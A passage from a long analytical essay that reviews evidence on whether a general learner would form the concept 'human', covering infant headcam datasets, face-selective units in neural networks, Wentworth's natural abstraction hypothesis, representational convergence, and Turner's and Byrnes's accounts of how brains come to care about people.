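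Researchers also now have footage from more families. BabyView has 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, and *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses it to train networks that connect images with language. According to *EgoBabyVLM*, earlier work established that networks can learn from infants' video which words go with which objects, but it remains unclear how robust and general this learning is.

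SAYCam and BabyView both begin at six months, so networks trained on them miss the earlier period when faces fill about a quarter of a baby's view, and start when infants see fewer faces. In 2023 Saber Sheybani and colleagues used a collection that includes younger infants and found that networks learned best when their training began with the youngest infants' video. They attributed this to the slowness and simplicity of the early views. A parent's face close to a baby who can't move around provides a slow, simple view, so early faces might help a network learn to see without the network having any special use for faces.

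### Networks trained on a chick's view

A camera worn by a baby captures only a small sample of what the baby sees, but experimenters can control nearly everything a newborn chick sees. In Justin Wood's laboratory, chicks grow up in chambers where the only object is a virtual one on a screen. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of such a chamber and collected the images a chick would see as it moved around. They trained networks to respond similarly to images that came close together in time. Like the chicks, the networks could then recognise the object from new angles.

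This is good evidence that a general learner can recognise an object after experience as limited as a chick's. It explains less about imprinting, because the researchers again needed a classifier with labels to find out what the networks had learned, and unlike an imprinted chick, the networks had no tendency to approach the object or stay near it.

### Learning categories without any labels

Ren, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories*, designed a network that forms its own categories as images arrive, and trained it partly on SAYCam. The network stores a prototype for each category, which is an average of the images assigned to it so far. When a new image arrives, the network measures its distance, d, from the nearest prototype. It then estimates the probability that the image belongs to a new category as

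sigmoid((d/τ − β)/γ),

where sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the network learns τ, β and γ during training. If the probability is above a threshold, the network starts a new category. Otherwise it adds the image to an existing one and moves the prototype slightly towards it.

Suppose such a network received a baby's view of a kitchen. The first close-up of the father's face would be far from the prototypes for the table and the window, so the network would start a new category. The next face might be close enough to join it. A hand holding a spoon probably wouldn't be, because it looks very different from a face. The network could therefore end up with separate categories for faces and hands and no category for people. To group a face with a hand, it would need some basis for treating parts of the same body as alike, such as the fact that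 they often appear and move together. Fausey and colleagues found that hands and faces appear together in infants' views more often than chance would predict, so those views contain at least the first of these cues.

Ren and colleagues report that their network recognised categories much better than other methods that learn without labels. This supports the idea that a learner can find useful categories without being told what they are, but it is not evidence that "human" would be one of them.

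### Units that respond to faces

Other researchers have looked for units in networks that respond more to faces than to anything else. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network on ten million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. The network had to reconstruct each frame while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. The researchers then searched for the unit that best separated faces from other pictures. Its responses classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for labeling every picture "no face". Other units responded to human bodies and to cats.

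When Le's group removed images containing faces from the training set, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter's. So this network needed to train on faces to develop a good face unit. The people who uploaded the videos also selected what the network learned from, much as babies and carers select what head cameras record. A network trained on YouTube may well learn about faces and cats because people like to film them.

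By contrast, the version of AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained without faces still developed some face-selective parts. They started with ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs and used software and two human raters to remove pictures with human or other primate faces, along with cartoons and other artefacts with human-like faces. They also dropped categories with too few remaining pictures, which left 662,619 pictures in 736 categories. They then trained the network to name each picture's category.

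They then looked for face-selective channels in the network's fifth layer. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter to different parts of a picture. A channel counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to any of the other 204 categories, and significantly more strongly than to the category in second place.

| Measure | AlexNet trained with faces | AlexNet trained without faces |
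|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels | 4 | 2 |
| Average response to faces, divided by response to the next category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Stronger response to upright faces than upside-down ones | Yes | No |
| Faces correctly classified as faces | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Photographs matched to the right person, out of 133 people | 65.9% | 69.3% |

Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two face-selective channels, so the result did not depend on one training run. ResNet-18, a more modern network, also classified faces well after similar training. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many objects has so many features that some combination of them will fit faces.

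The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for a face category than they seem. The 86.5% came from a new classifier trained on 70 labelled faces and 70 labelled examples of each other category. The classifier that identified individuals was trained on 250 labelled photographs of each person. These tests show that the network's features are useful for learning about faces, but a network that had never grouped faces together could also pass the tests. The network trained without faces may have been slightly better at identifying individuals because it represented faces as less alike.

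The face-selective channels don't depend on a classifier, but there are only one or two of them. The fifth layer has 256 channels, so if these were divided equally among the 205 categories, each category would draw the strongest response from 1.25 channels. This comparison is rough, because a channel counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to the next category. Even so, faces seem to have got about as many channels as an ordinary category might, and those channels responded to faces only 29% more strongly than to the next category, which is much weaker selectivity than that of the face-selective regions in adult brains.

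The network had probably also learned from the faces of dogs and cats. The raters removed the faces of humans and other primates, but their instructions did not cover dogs or cats, and ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog. A network trained to tell spaniels from terriers will process many images of two eyes above a nose and mouth. To find out whether general experience with objects is enough to produce face channels, researchers would need to remove all animal faces. Exposure to animal faces may also be one reason why the network developed weak face channels while monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face regions.

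Baek and colleagues went further in 2021 by leaving AlexNet untrained, with its connections at random starting values. They still found units that responded more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. A classifier could use these units to detect faces. If the same were true of brains, a newborn could have face-selective neurons that neither learning nor natural selection had specifically produced.

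This possibility is worth taking seriously, but the result is easy to overinterpret. AlexNet's fifth layer has 43,264 units, each a random combination of simple features, so some are likely to match the oval outlines and regular layout of faces. The researchers could pick out those units because they knew which pictures were faces. A baby with similar neurons would still need something to connect the right ones to its eye movements, and random wiring doesn't explain why that connection would favour faces over flowers.

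The three experiments suggest that units with some response to faces arise easily, but that a strong and specific response requires experience of faces. The evidence that a network can form a distinct face category without face labels comes mainly from Le's group, because Xu's deprived network treated faces much like other objects and Baek's was untrained.

### What the training rewards

A network's face category is also no more important to it than its other categories. Training adjusts a network to improve its score on a task, called its objective, and none of the objectives in these experiments is defined in terms of people. The network that fills in missing blocks, for example, is trained to reduce its average error across all of them, so a block of wallpaper counts as much as a block of the mother's face. A nearby face affects training more than a distant one because it covers more blocks,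 but the same is true of a nearby chair.

Training a network to guess which episode a frame came from may even make it less likely to learn to recognise the child's mother. She appears in a large share of the episodes, so recognising her does little to narrow down which one a frame came from. Her jumper would be a better clue, because she changes it every day. A visiting aunt who appeared in only one episode would be better still, although the child might hardly know her.

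In Ren's network, some categories matter more than others only because they are more common. Each category has a weight that depends on its share of recent images. The network is more likely to assign an ambiguous image to a category with a high weight, and when its memory is full, it deletes the category with the lowest weight. In a nursery where faces are always in view, the network would be unlikely to delete "face". After a few weeks in a furniture shop with no people in it, the same network might delete "face" to make room for a new category of furniture.

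These networks also can't pay attention to people the way a baby does, because researchers choose which frames the networks receive and in what order. A fairer test of whether a general learner would come to seek people out needs a network that controls its own movements.

In a similar experiment in 2023, Joshua McGraw, Donsuk Lee and Justin Wood put neural networks in virtual fish bodies and raised them in virtual tanks with other fish. The networks learned from rewards, including a reward for curiosity, and had no built-in preference for their own kind. They came to prefer members of the group they had grown up with to members of another group, as real fish do. A learner can therefore become attracted to its companions without an initial bias towards them. But its preference depends on what it grew up with, as with a chick that follows a red box, so a learner raised among chairs might prefer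 chairs.

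## The argument that any capable learner would form the concept of a human

The networks trained on children's video learned features that separate hands from feet, but none of them clearly formed the category "human". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has given a reason to expect that a more capable learner would. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he states it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is that a learner can predict how most things affect the rest of the world using much less information than a full description of them would contain. He also hypothesizes that the short summaries that suffice are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

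If Wentworth is right, people could look inside an AI system and find concepts they recognise. A 2021 review of the hypothesis called it safe to say that "human" is a natural abstraction. The review mentions neural networks that represent trees simply, sometimes with a single unit, but gives no separate argument for humans.

### What makes a summary natural

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth illustrates the idea with a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's measurements, so most details soon become useless for prediction. Only a few quantities remain useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. These quantities are the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine, because they depend on the gas, not the observer.

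Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a more general test. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different concepts to do so. Alice's concept, Λ, is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows Λ, neither observation tells her anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
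- Redundancy: she can work out Λ from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a box meets both conditions. It can be determined from either half of the box, and someone who knows it would learn nothing more about one half from the exact state of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's concept is a natural latent, any concepts of Bob's that account for everything connecting X₁ and X₂ determine its value. Alice can read her concept off either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of what connects them. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

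To apply this to people, let the two observations be two large groups of strangers, and let Λ be the general facts about humans, for example that they walk on two legs, sleep and talk. A learner could work out these facts from either group. Once it knew them, studying one group would tell it little more about the other, unless the groups shared something else, such as a language. So there is a decent informal case that "human" roughly passes the test.

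However, the proof assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to a learner that has no reason to predict what people do. It also shows only that someone who knew Bob's concepts could work out Alice's, not that Bob has a single concept matching hers. His information about humans might be spread across concepts for faces, voices and clothes. Wentworth acknowledges in *The Plan* that the theory explains much less about how learners represent information than about which information they need.

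### Babies as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell also cite babies. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell don't make this argument about the category "human", but someone could extend it:

1. Infants distinguish people from other things within months, after meeting only a few people.
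2. A learner can find a category this quickly only if its members are very similar to one another and clearly different from everything else.
3. People therefore form a cluster that is easy to find.
4. Other capable learners that observe the same world will find the same cluster, and so form the category "human".

Infants find faces quickly, but they are slower to distinguish humans from other animals. They also have a lot of data to learn from. A three-month-old may know only a few people, but has already seen their faces for a couple of hundred hours.

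Infants may find people quickly because they are built to look for them, rather than because people form an obvious cluster. A smoke alarm responds within seconds to the first smoke it encounters because engineers designed it to, so its speed is no evidence of how easily other learners would discover smoke. Similarly, chicks hatched in the dark approach a head the first time they see one.

Babies' built-in biases are too coarse to pick out humans, so babies probably learn what is distinctive about people, and they do so within a year. This is some evidence that the category is not hard to find. But the biases, along with attentive carers, give babies unusually good examples to learn from. Networks trained without faces form weak face categories, which suggests that a learner without that help might take much longer.

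It is also unclear what it means for a cluster to be easy to find in general, because how close together things are depends on how the learner measures similarity. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, explain why the philosopher W. V. Quine thought learners need some built-in measure. A child who hears "yellow" while looking at a banana could take it to mean all yellow things, this banana only, or this banana and a certain blue car. Quine answered that the child already finds yellow more similar to orange than to blue. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, distinguish categories that are natural because of how the world is from those that are natural because of how the mind works. We can't tell which kind "human" is from how quickly an infant picks out people.

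Different learners find different categories easy. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented object categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to neural networks. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, and in one condition only one pair had labels. When the pictures were easy to compare, children scored 100% on categories defined by shape and 69% on those defined by size, while the networks scored 53% and 91%.

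The comparison wasn't quite even, because the networks also received information about whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category. The children had years of experience with objects, so their preference for shape may be learned. Still, someone who watched only the children would have concluded that shape categories are the obvious ones, which wasn't true for the networks.

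### Enough data can outweigh a prior

A defender of the hypothesis could accept that babies have built-in help and say it doesn't matter. Wentworth argues that with enough data, learners that start with very different expectations, or priors, will end up agreeing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why. After each observation, the learner multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by a factor that measures how strongly the observation favours the first.

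Here is a toy calculation with invented numbers. A learner starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that "human" is a useful category, and each observation favours the category by a factor of 1.1. After n observations, the odds are

1.1ⁿ / 1,000.

The odds become even when n = ln(1,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 72.5, so the learner needs about 73 observations. Another 73 bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. A learner that started at one in a million would reach even odds after 145 observations, only twice as many. Real observations would count for less, since a hundred glimpses of the same parent are not independent. But a learner that lives among people gets far more than a few hundred glimpses.

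This is a good reason to think that a learner doesn't need a built-in bias towards people to form the category. It also makes the infant evidence much less important, because if a learner can form the category with almost any prior, it hardly matters how fast babies learn with theirs. It would be more useful to study learners that form the category despite lacking a particular bias, such as people born blind, who never use a visual face detector.

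The calculation only works if the learner gives the category some chance to begin with, because multiplying odds of zero always gives zero. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that makes this a serious problem. Fodor held that all learning consists of testing hypotheses, and that nobody can test a hypothesis they can't represent, so a learner could never acquire a concept it couldn't build from its existing ones. Clatterbuck and Gentry reply that some kinds of learning change the features a learner uses to compare things, which lets it form categories it couldn't form before. If they are right, a learner that begins without the means to represent "human" may still acquire them, but the toy calculation doesn't describe how.

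Data can overturn a learner's beliefs, but it does not determine what the learner attends to or finds rewarding. After 146 observations, the learner in the example is nearly certain that "human" is a useful category, yet it may find people no more interesting than any other object. More observations alone won't change this, because Bayes' rule updates beliefs and has no term for interest or reward.

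What a learner attends to also affects how much data it gets. Wentworth accepts this in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he writes that an alien who could see Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees, because "Indifference has a similar effect to lack of data." The same alien might never make the 73 observations it needs to find people.

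### What a learner can sense and what it needs

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this point much further, arguing that learners form the same concepts only when they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. For example, a system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", but an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera will not.

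The essay describes an imaginary game designed to isolate the effect of goals. It is played on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, and a player can change the colour of any square. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the middle black. Both see the same grid and have the same small memory, but the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". The essay doesn't report an experiment, but the prediction is plausible.

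In the comments, Wentworth agrees that learners need to interact with mostly the same environment. He thinks they can have different senses if they are capable enough, since humans can't see radio waves or infrared light but have learned to use both. He says their goals can also differ, as long as the goals are demanding enough to require general-purpose abilities. If learners failed to converge because their goals differed, he says, that would count against his hypothesis. A highly capable system could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take vastly more computation.

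Wentworth holds that narrower learners use different subsets of a fixed set of concepts. A mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but it won't have a slightly different version of it. A generally capable learner can pick up any concept in the set when it needs to. The players in the grid game are too specialised to count against this view, since neither would ever have to do anything but play the game.

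This defence weakens the hypothesis. Humans worked out what honeybees' dances mean, as Wentworth would expect, but only after years of deliberate study, and most people get by without the concepts that bees use. If the concept "human" were available in the same sense, a capable learner could form it but might never have a reason to.

The argument for "human" is better than the one for the honeybee's dance. One reader of the essay pointed out that if both players shared a grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict what would happen to it. People have covered much of the Earth with roads, farms and lights, so a learner that has to predict many things about the planet's surface will do better with a model of people. Wentworth expects a highly capable AI to keep track of most general properties of humans for this kind of reason. The argument is convincing for a learner with broad goals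 that shares a world with many people, but not for every capable learner.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, are more sceptical of convergence. They argue that what an animal or network represents depends on what it can sense, what it can do and what it needs. They suspect that a bee with more data and a bigger brain would still not represent the world as a human does. They allow that some features may be common to all animals. For example, sight, touch and echolocation all reveal solid obstacles.

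Bosch and colleagues have good evidence that existing animals and networks differ systematically. But Wentworth also expects specialised learners to differ, so this evidence doesn't settle what a much more general learner would do. A fair test would need a generally capable learner that developed without human influence, and nobody has one.

### Human, animal or agent

Even if all capable learners chose from the same set of concepts, they might not choose the same one. John Maxwell, another commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, there is one natural way to divide up a subject, and every learner will find it. In the "useful" version, there are several good ways, but few enough that a system searching widely would probably find the one people use.

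Wentworth's own example fits the useful version better. He describes a set of points that one method might sort into six clusters, another into three and another into two. The methods won't produce a continuous range of answers, but they can still disagree about the number of clusters.

Living things can be grouped in a similar way. "Mammal" would also do well on the test that "human" roughly passes, because a learner could work out the general facts about mammals from any large and varied sample of them. "Agent" is another useful grouping, and it cuts across the others because it includes some robots. A learner could have all these categories, but nothing in the theory makes "human" the most important.

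Infants seem to learn broader categories, such as "animate" and "mammal", first. If learning a category early were a sign that it is natural, "animal" would be more likely to be a natural category than "human".

The best category also depends on the learner's task. A self-driving car has to detect anything that might step into the road, including deer. A system that predicts which drugs will be safe for patients has to distinguish humans from mice. Adults also draw the line between humans and animals differently. The psychologist Richard Nisbett has suggested that people in the West found evolution harder to accept than people in East Asia did because Westerners separated humans more sharply from animals. Both groups could tell a person from a monkey, but they disagreed about how much the difference mattered.

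So a capable learner could at least as plausibly form the concept "animal" or "agent" as the concept "human". But a learner that has to predict speech, law or medicine will need the narrower concept, and most large AI systems learn from human writing about all three.

### Data made by people

These systems almost certainly have the category "human", but this doesn't show that learners without built-in biases will form it, because people produced nearly everything the systems learn from, and people find other people interesting. Photographers point their cameras at faces, and novelists write mostly about characters. English uses "who" mainly for people and "which" mainly for things, so a model that learns to predict the next word has to learn something about the difference.

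Maxwell makes a similar point about photographs with English captions. To predict the captions, a system has to understand the pictures in terms of the concepts that English speakers use, so training rewards it for learning those concepts even though its designers haven't built in a preference for them. A language model therefore doesn't count here as a learner without priors, since some of what evolution built into people reaches it through what they choose to write and photograph.

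Researchers have debated this mostly in connection with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, neural networks will come to represent the world in the same way as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work as evidence that different AI systems share concepts.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review the evidence in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. In one study, Schnaus and colleagues matched categories in a vision network to words in a language model using only the similarities among the categories and among the words. The method correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard set of small photographs with ten classes, none of which is people, compared with 10% for guessing. In another study, Du and colleagues asked which object people and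 two AI models judged to be the odd one out. The models' judgements closely resembled the human ones and depended on dimensions such as whether an object was related to animals.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that the similarity is real but reject the conclusion that it reveals the basic structure of reality. They say it may arise because people on Earth generated all the data. If photographers and writers divide the world the same way, a network trained on photographs and another trained on text could both learn that division from them.

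Other recent papers disagree about how much networks converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found more modest similarities, which they interpret as convergence on local structure that matters for particular tasks. Their paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), calls this an "Aristotelian" view.

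Some of the similarity may come from the networks' design rather than from any data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. On a scale where 1 means two models represent things identically, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and data. The figures are good evidence that a high score needn't reflect learning about the world. They don't rule out that training teaches models something in common, because the similarity between untrained models could be more superficial than the similarity between trained ones.

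*Representing Beauty* (2025) disputes that shared data or design explains the convergence, and cites evidence that neural networks and human brains represent things in similar ways. This reply is weak because human brains develop among the same people who produce the networks' data. Evidence from other species would be better. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Cichy and colleagues in which the brains of humans and macaques responded to 92 pictures of objects in related ways. Macaques don't learn from the internet, so human writing can't explain the similarity. But they have eyes and brains much like ours, and humans chose the pictures.

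A stronger test would train networks on unlabeled footage from cameras placed at random across the Earth's surface, so that nobody chose what to film, and check whether the networks formed the category "human". Most of that footage would contain no people. Until someone runs a test like this, the success of models trained on the internet is good evidence that a general learner can pick up the category from human data, but weak evidence that it would find the category without people to point it out.

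## How a brain might come to care about the people it detects

A system trained on human writing can know a great deal about people without caring what happens to them. Most people do care about at least some others, presumably partly because of evolution. But a baby has its genes long before its brain has learned what a person is, so it isn't obvious how genes could make the baby care about people. Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes, who both work on AI alignment, have each proposed an answer that they hope will also help people build AI systems that care about humans.

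### Finding a concept in a brain

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't locate learned concepts in a brain, for much the same reason that engineers can't specify in advance where an AI system will store them. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees. They could write a program that counts the trees in the system's model of the world and rewards the system for a higher count. But the system will learn its concept of a tree during training, and nobody can say beforehand which parts of the system will encode that concept, so the engineers can't tell the program where to look.

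Turner accepts that genes help build the whole adult brain, including its concepts, but he claims they can't wire up a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, someone is thinking about death or their family, for example. Each brain learns these concepts for itself, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Signals from the retina, however, always arrive along the same nerves, so genes could connect a crude detector of cute faces to those nerves and have it trigger a reward.

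Turner says that at least one of three things must be true:

- It is possible to find learned concepts inside a brain or network, and evolution found a way to do it.
- Evolution found a way, but AI designers can't copy it.
- Genes can't directly reach most of the interesting things that people think about.

Turner defends the third possibility. The first would suggest that designers could locate "person" inside a trained network. The third would mean that people come to care about one another through something simpler. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, expects that designers will be able to use similar indirect methods.

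Evolution could solve this problem if every brain developed the concept "person" in the same place relative to its other concepts, because a built-in circuit could then monitor that place. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would monitor the wrong place in their brains. If the circuit were an important cause of caring about people, blind people would lack whatever it contributes. Turner concludes that the circuit either doesn't matter much or doesn't exist.

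The brain scans of blind people weaken this argument, because they show face-selective regions in roughly the same places as in sighted people. Turner's conclusion may still be right, because a circuit that has to find one concept needs a much more precise location than a whole region, and neurons that respond to faces may not represent people in general.

Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he gave about 8% to a slightly different claim, that genes reach several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of an argument from the 1950s about chicks. Konrad Lorenz had called their pecking innate. Daniel Lehrman objected that this doesn't explain how the behaviour develops, and cited research by Kuo that traced it to movements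 chicks make inside the egg. The drop from 8% to 3% seems poorly supported, because Lehrman's argument is a good reason to look for a mechanism but hardly makes it less likely that genes reach concepts by some indirect path.

The size of the genome doesn't settle the matter either. According to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), the genome can hold only a tiny fraction of the information needed to specify the connections of an arbitrary brain circuit. Genes therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one. But animals are born able to do a lot, so compact rules can evidently build complicated abilities, and one of those rules might lead to a concept of people.

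### Values that grow out of rewards

If genes can't reach the concept "person", caring about people has to start from something simpler, which in Pope and Turner's shard theory is reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This forms a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations and here favours friendship. *Shard Theory*, a 2024 review of the relevant psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory resembles established ideas about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on how the brain learns values. The smile example also assumes that a friend's smile is rewarding,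 which is much of what a theory of caring needs to explain.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Much of his evidence concerns heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that the average heritability was 0.49 and that growing up in the same family typically had little effect. Empathy, moral intuitions and political views are all partly heritable. The heritability of helpful behaviour also rises between the ages of two and seven. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as children gain experience.

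This is good evidence that genes affect how much people care about others, but it doesn't show how. Mathematical ability is heritable too, and Turner doubts that genes contain any circuits for mathematics. Byrnes suggests that heritability rises with age because people take time to find the ways of living that suit their built-in rewards. A child who finds helping especially rewarding may have few chances to discover this by age two and many more by seven. Pope expects genes to explain about half of the variation in people's values anyway. Twin studies also reveal very little about what all humans share. If everyone had the same built-in face detector, its heritability would be zero, because there would be no differences to explain.

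Miller also objects to the inaccessibility argument itself. Genes build a spine without first scanning a finished one, so he sees no reason they would need to scan a brain to build values. But a spine develops in much the same way in everyone, whereas a circuit for caring about people has to connect to a concept that each brain learns from its own experience.

### From a face to compassion

Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees that brains learn their concepts and tries to explain how those concepts come to trigger built-in reactions. He proposed a circuit for this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and published a revised version in May 2026.

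He divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with largely random connections and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and sends out rewards. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, the first system could learn almost anything, and the second determines what it has to learn. The Steering Subsystem contains no concept of a friend or a job, but it can respond to signals such as pain, pleasure and arousal.

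Suppose Maya is at home with a headache when her friend Tom walks in, grinning because he has just been offered a job. On Byrnes's account, her brain reacts in six steps:

1. Tom's face, walk and voice set off rough, built-in detectors in Maya's brainstem. These switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific".
2. Maya's eyes and attention turn to Tom, so her cortex is now occupied with him and not with whatever she was thinking about before.
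3. For a fraction of a second, the signal also cuts off her attention to her own body. The part of her cortex that represents feelings no longer has to match her headache, so it settles on whatever feeling fits the rest of her thoughts. She is thinking about a grinning friend, so it settles on pleasure.
4. A predictor, which learned to recognise pleasure from Maya's own experiences of it, tells the Steering Subsystem that pleasure is present.
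5. The Steering Subsystem combines this with the "thinking of a conspecific" signal and treats the pleasure as Tom's.
6. Another signal records whether Tom is a friend or an enemy. He is a friend, so his pleasure is rewarding to Maya. If he were an enemy, the same grin would be unpleasant, and she would enjoy seeing him miserable. The more important the encounter feels to her, the stronger her reaction.

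The fourth step depends on Maya's brain connecting a grin with pleasure. In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains that she could learn this by noticing that she tends to smile when she feels pleased. The connection then works in reverse when she sees someone else smile. But the predictor that makes this connection must not learn from Tom's grin. If it did, it would stop responding to grins, because Tom often grins when Maya feels no pleasure. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while Maya is paying attention to her own feelings.

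Maya can also care about Tom when he isn't there. Each time the built-in detectors respond to him, another predictor, which takes its input from the cortex, compares its output with the "thinking of a conspecific" signal and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. It gradually learns to associate thoughts about Tom with the signal, until a message from him or a memory of him is enough for it to switch the signal on. If Maya hears next week that the job has fallen through, she can feel bad for him without seeing his face or hearing his voice.

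Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, explains why a brain needs the mere thought of a friend's unhappiness to be unpleasant. If Maya were bothered only by seeing her friend Tom unhappy, she would soon learn to solve the problem by leaving the room. Because the thought of his bad luck also bothers her, she still has a reason to help him. Byrnes points out that most AI systems that learn from rewards don't get rewards from thoughts alone.

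He believes the same circuit makes people want others to like them. When Tom catches Maya's eye, he is probably thinking about her, so if he looks pleased, it is often because he sees her. Someone whose circuit responded mainly to eye contact might therefore seek approval more than other people's welfare.

Byrnes is much more confident about the detectors and predictors than about compassion and spite:

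| Part of the account | Byrnes's confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rough detectors of faces, gait and voices | "Rock-solid" | Newborns and chicks respond to face-like patterns and walking animals, but not only to their own species |
| A "thinking of a conspecific" signal | "Rock-solid" | Nearly all animals have built-in behaviour towards their own kind, such as mating and parenting, but Byrnes can only guess where the signal is |
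| Predictors that respond to absent things | "Rock-solid" | People react to a spider that they have only heard about |
| Control over attention and learning | "Pretty good" | Attention does jump to sudden sights, but how the brain would control learning is unclear |
| Reading other people's feelings | "Pretty good" | Mostly an inference from what the circuit would need |
| Compassion and spite | Speculative | Rats free trapped companions, but only those they are friendly towards |

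Byrnes seems too confident in the "thinking of a conspecific" signal. Animals might have one detector for mates, another for offspring and another for rivals, without any shared signal for their own kind. The newborns' interest in a hen also suggests that any shared signal in humans at first responds to much more than other people. He is right to be cautious about the rats, since they might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

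One reader suggested that people might have built-in reactions to facial expressions, which would make most of the steps about reading feelings unnecessary. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is a reasonable objection to a theory based only on faces, but blind people could have built-in reactions to tones of voice instead.

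If Byrnes is right, people don't automatically care about everyone they recognise as human. *Social drives 1* describes several ways sympathy can fail. Someone else's suffering is unpleasant, so people may look away or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or fine. They may also stop seeing the sufferer as a person at a gut level. Presumably they could still say that the sufferer was human, so they would have the category without valuing this member of it. The circuit can also produce sympathy for something that isn't a person, such as a teddy bear.

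### A crude detector that trains a better one

A commenter on Turner's post argued that evolution had solved the inaccessibility problem with "proxy matching". A proxy is a simple built-in circuit that tends to respond when the thing that matters is present. Early in life, it trains a more accurate learned detector, which then replaces it. In imprinting, the proxy might respond to anything large that moves and stays nearby, until the chick has learned what its mother looks like.

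A learned detector could become more accurate than the proxy that trained it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baby's proxy responds to 80 of every 100 views of people, missing the rest at random, and to 10 of every 100 views of other things. The learned detector has to predict these responses using information from the cortex. If the cortex represents people as a group, the best prediction is 80% for any person and 10% for anything else. A reaction that requires a prediction above 50% will then occur for every person, including the ones the proxy missed, and for nothing else.

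This only works if the cortex has already grouped people together and the proxy's mistakes are random. If the proxy always misses people who have turned away, and the cortex represents faces and backs separately, the learned detector will miss them too. If the cortex groups people with other animals, the baby may react to all animals. A rough genetic proxy for people could therefore be enough, but only if the brain has another way to form the category. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a capable learner will form such a category anyway.

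Turner replied that imprinting doesn't solve the problem, because a chick's proxy responds to things the chick can see, which were already accessible to genes. He also couldn't think of a proxy that would reliably lead to a concept such as "someone is cheating me". This objection is good for abstract concepts but weaker for people, who have faces, voices and a recognisable way of walking. Pope says that he and Turner both accept that genes can shape what an animal learns by giving it built-in reactions to what it senses. For caring about people, the two sides disagree mostly about whether this counts as genes accessing a concept.

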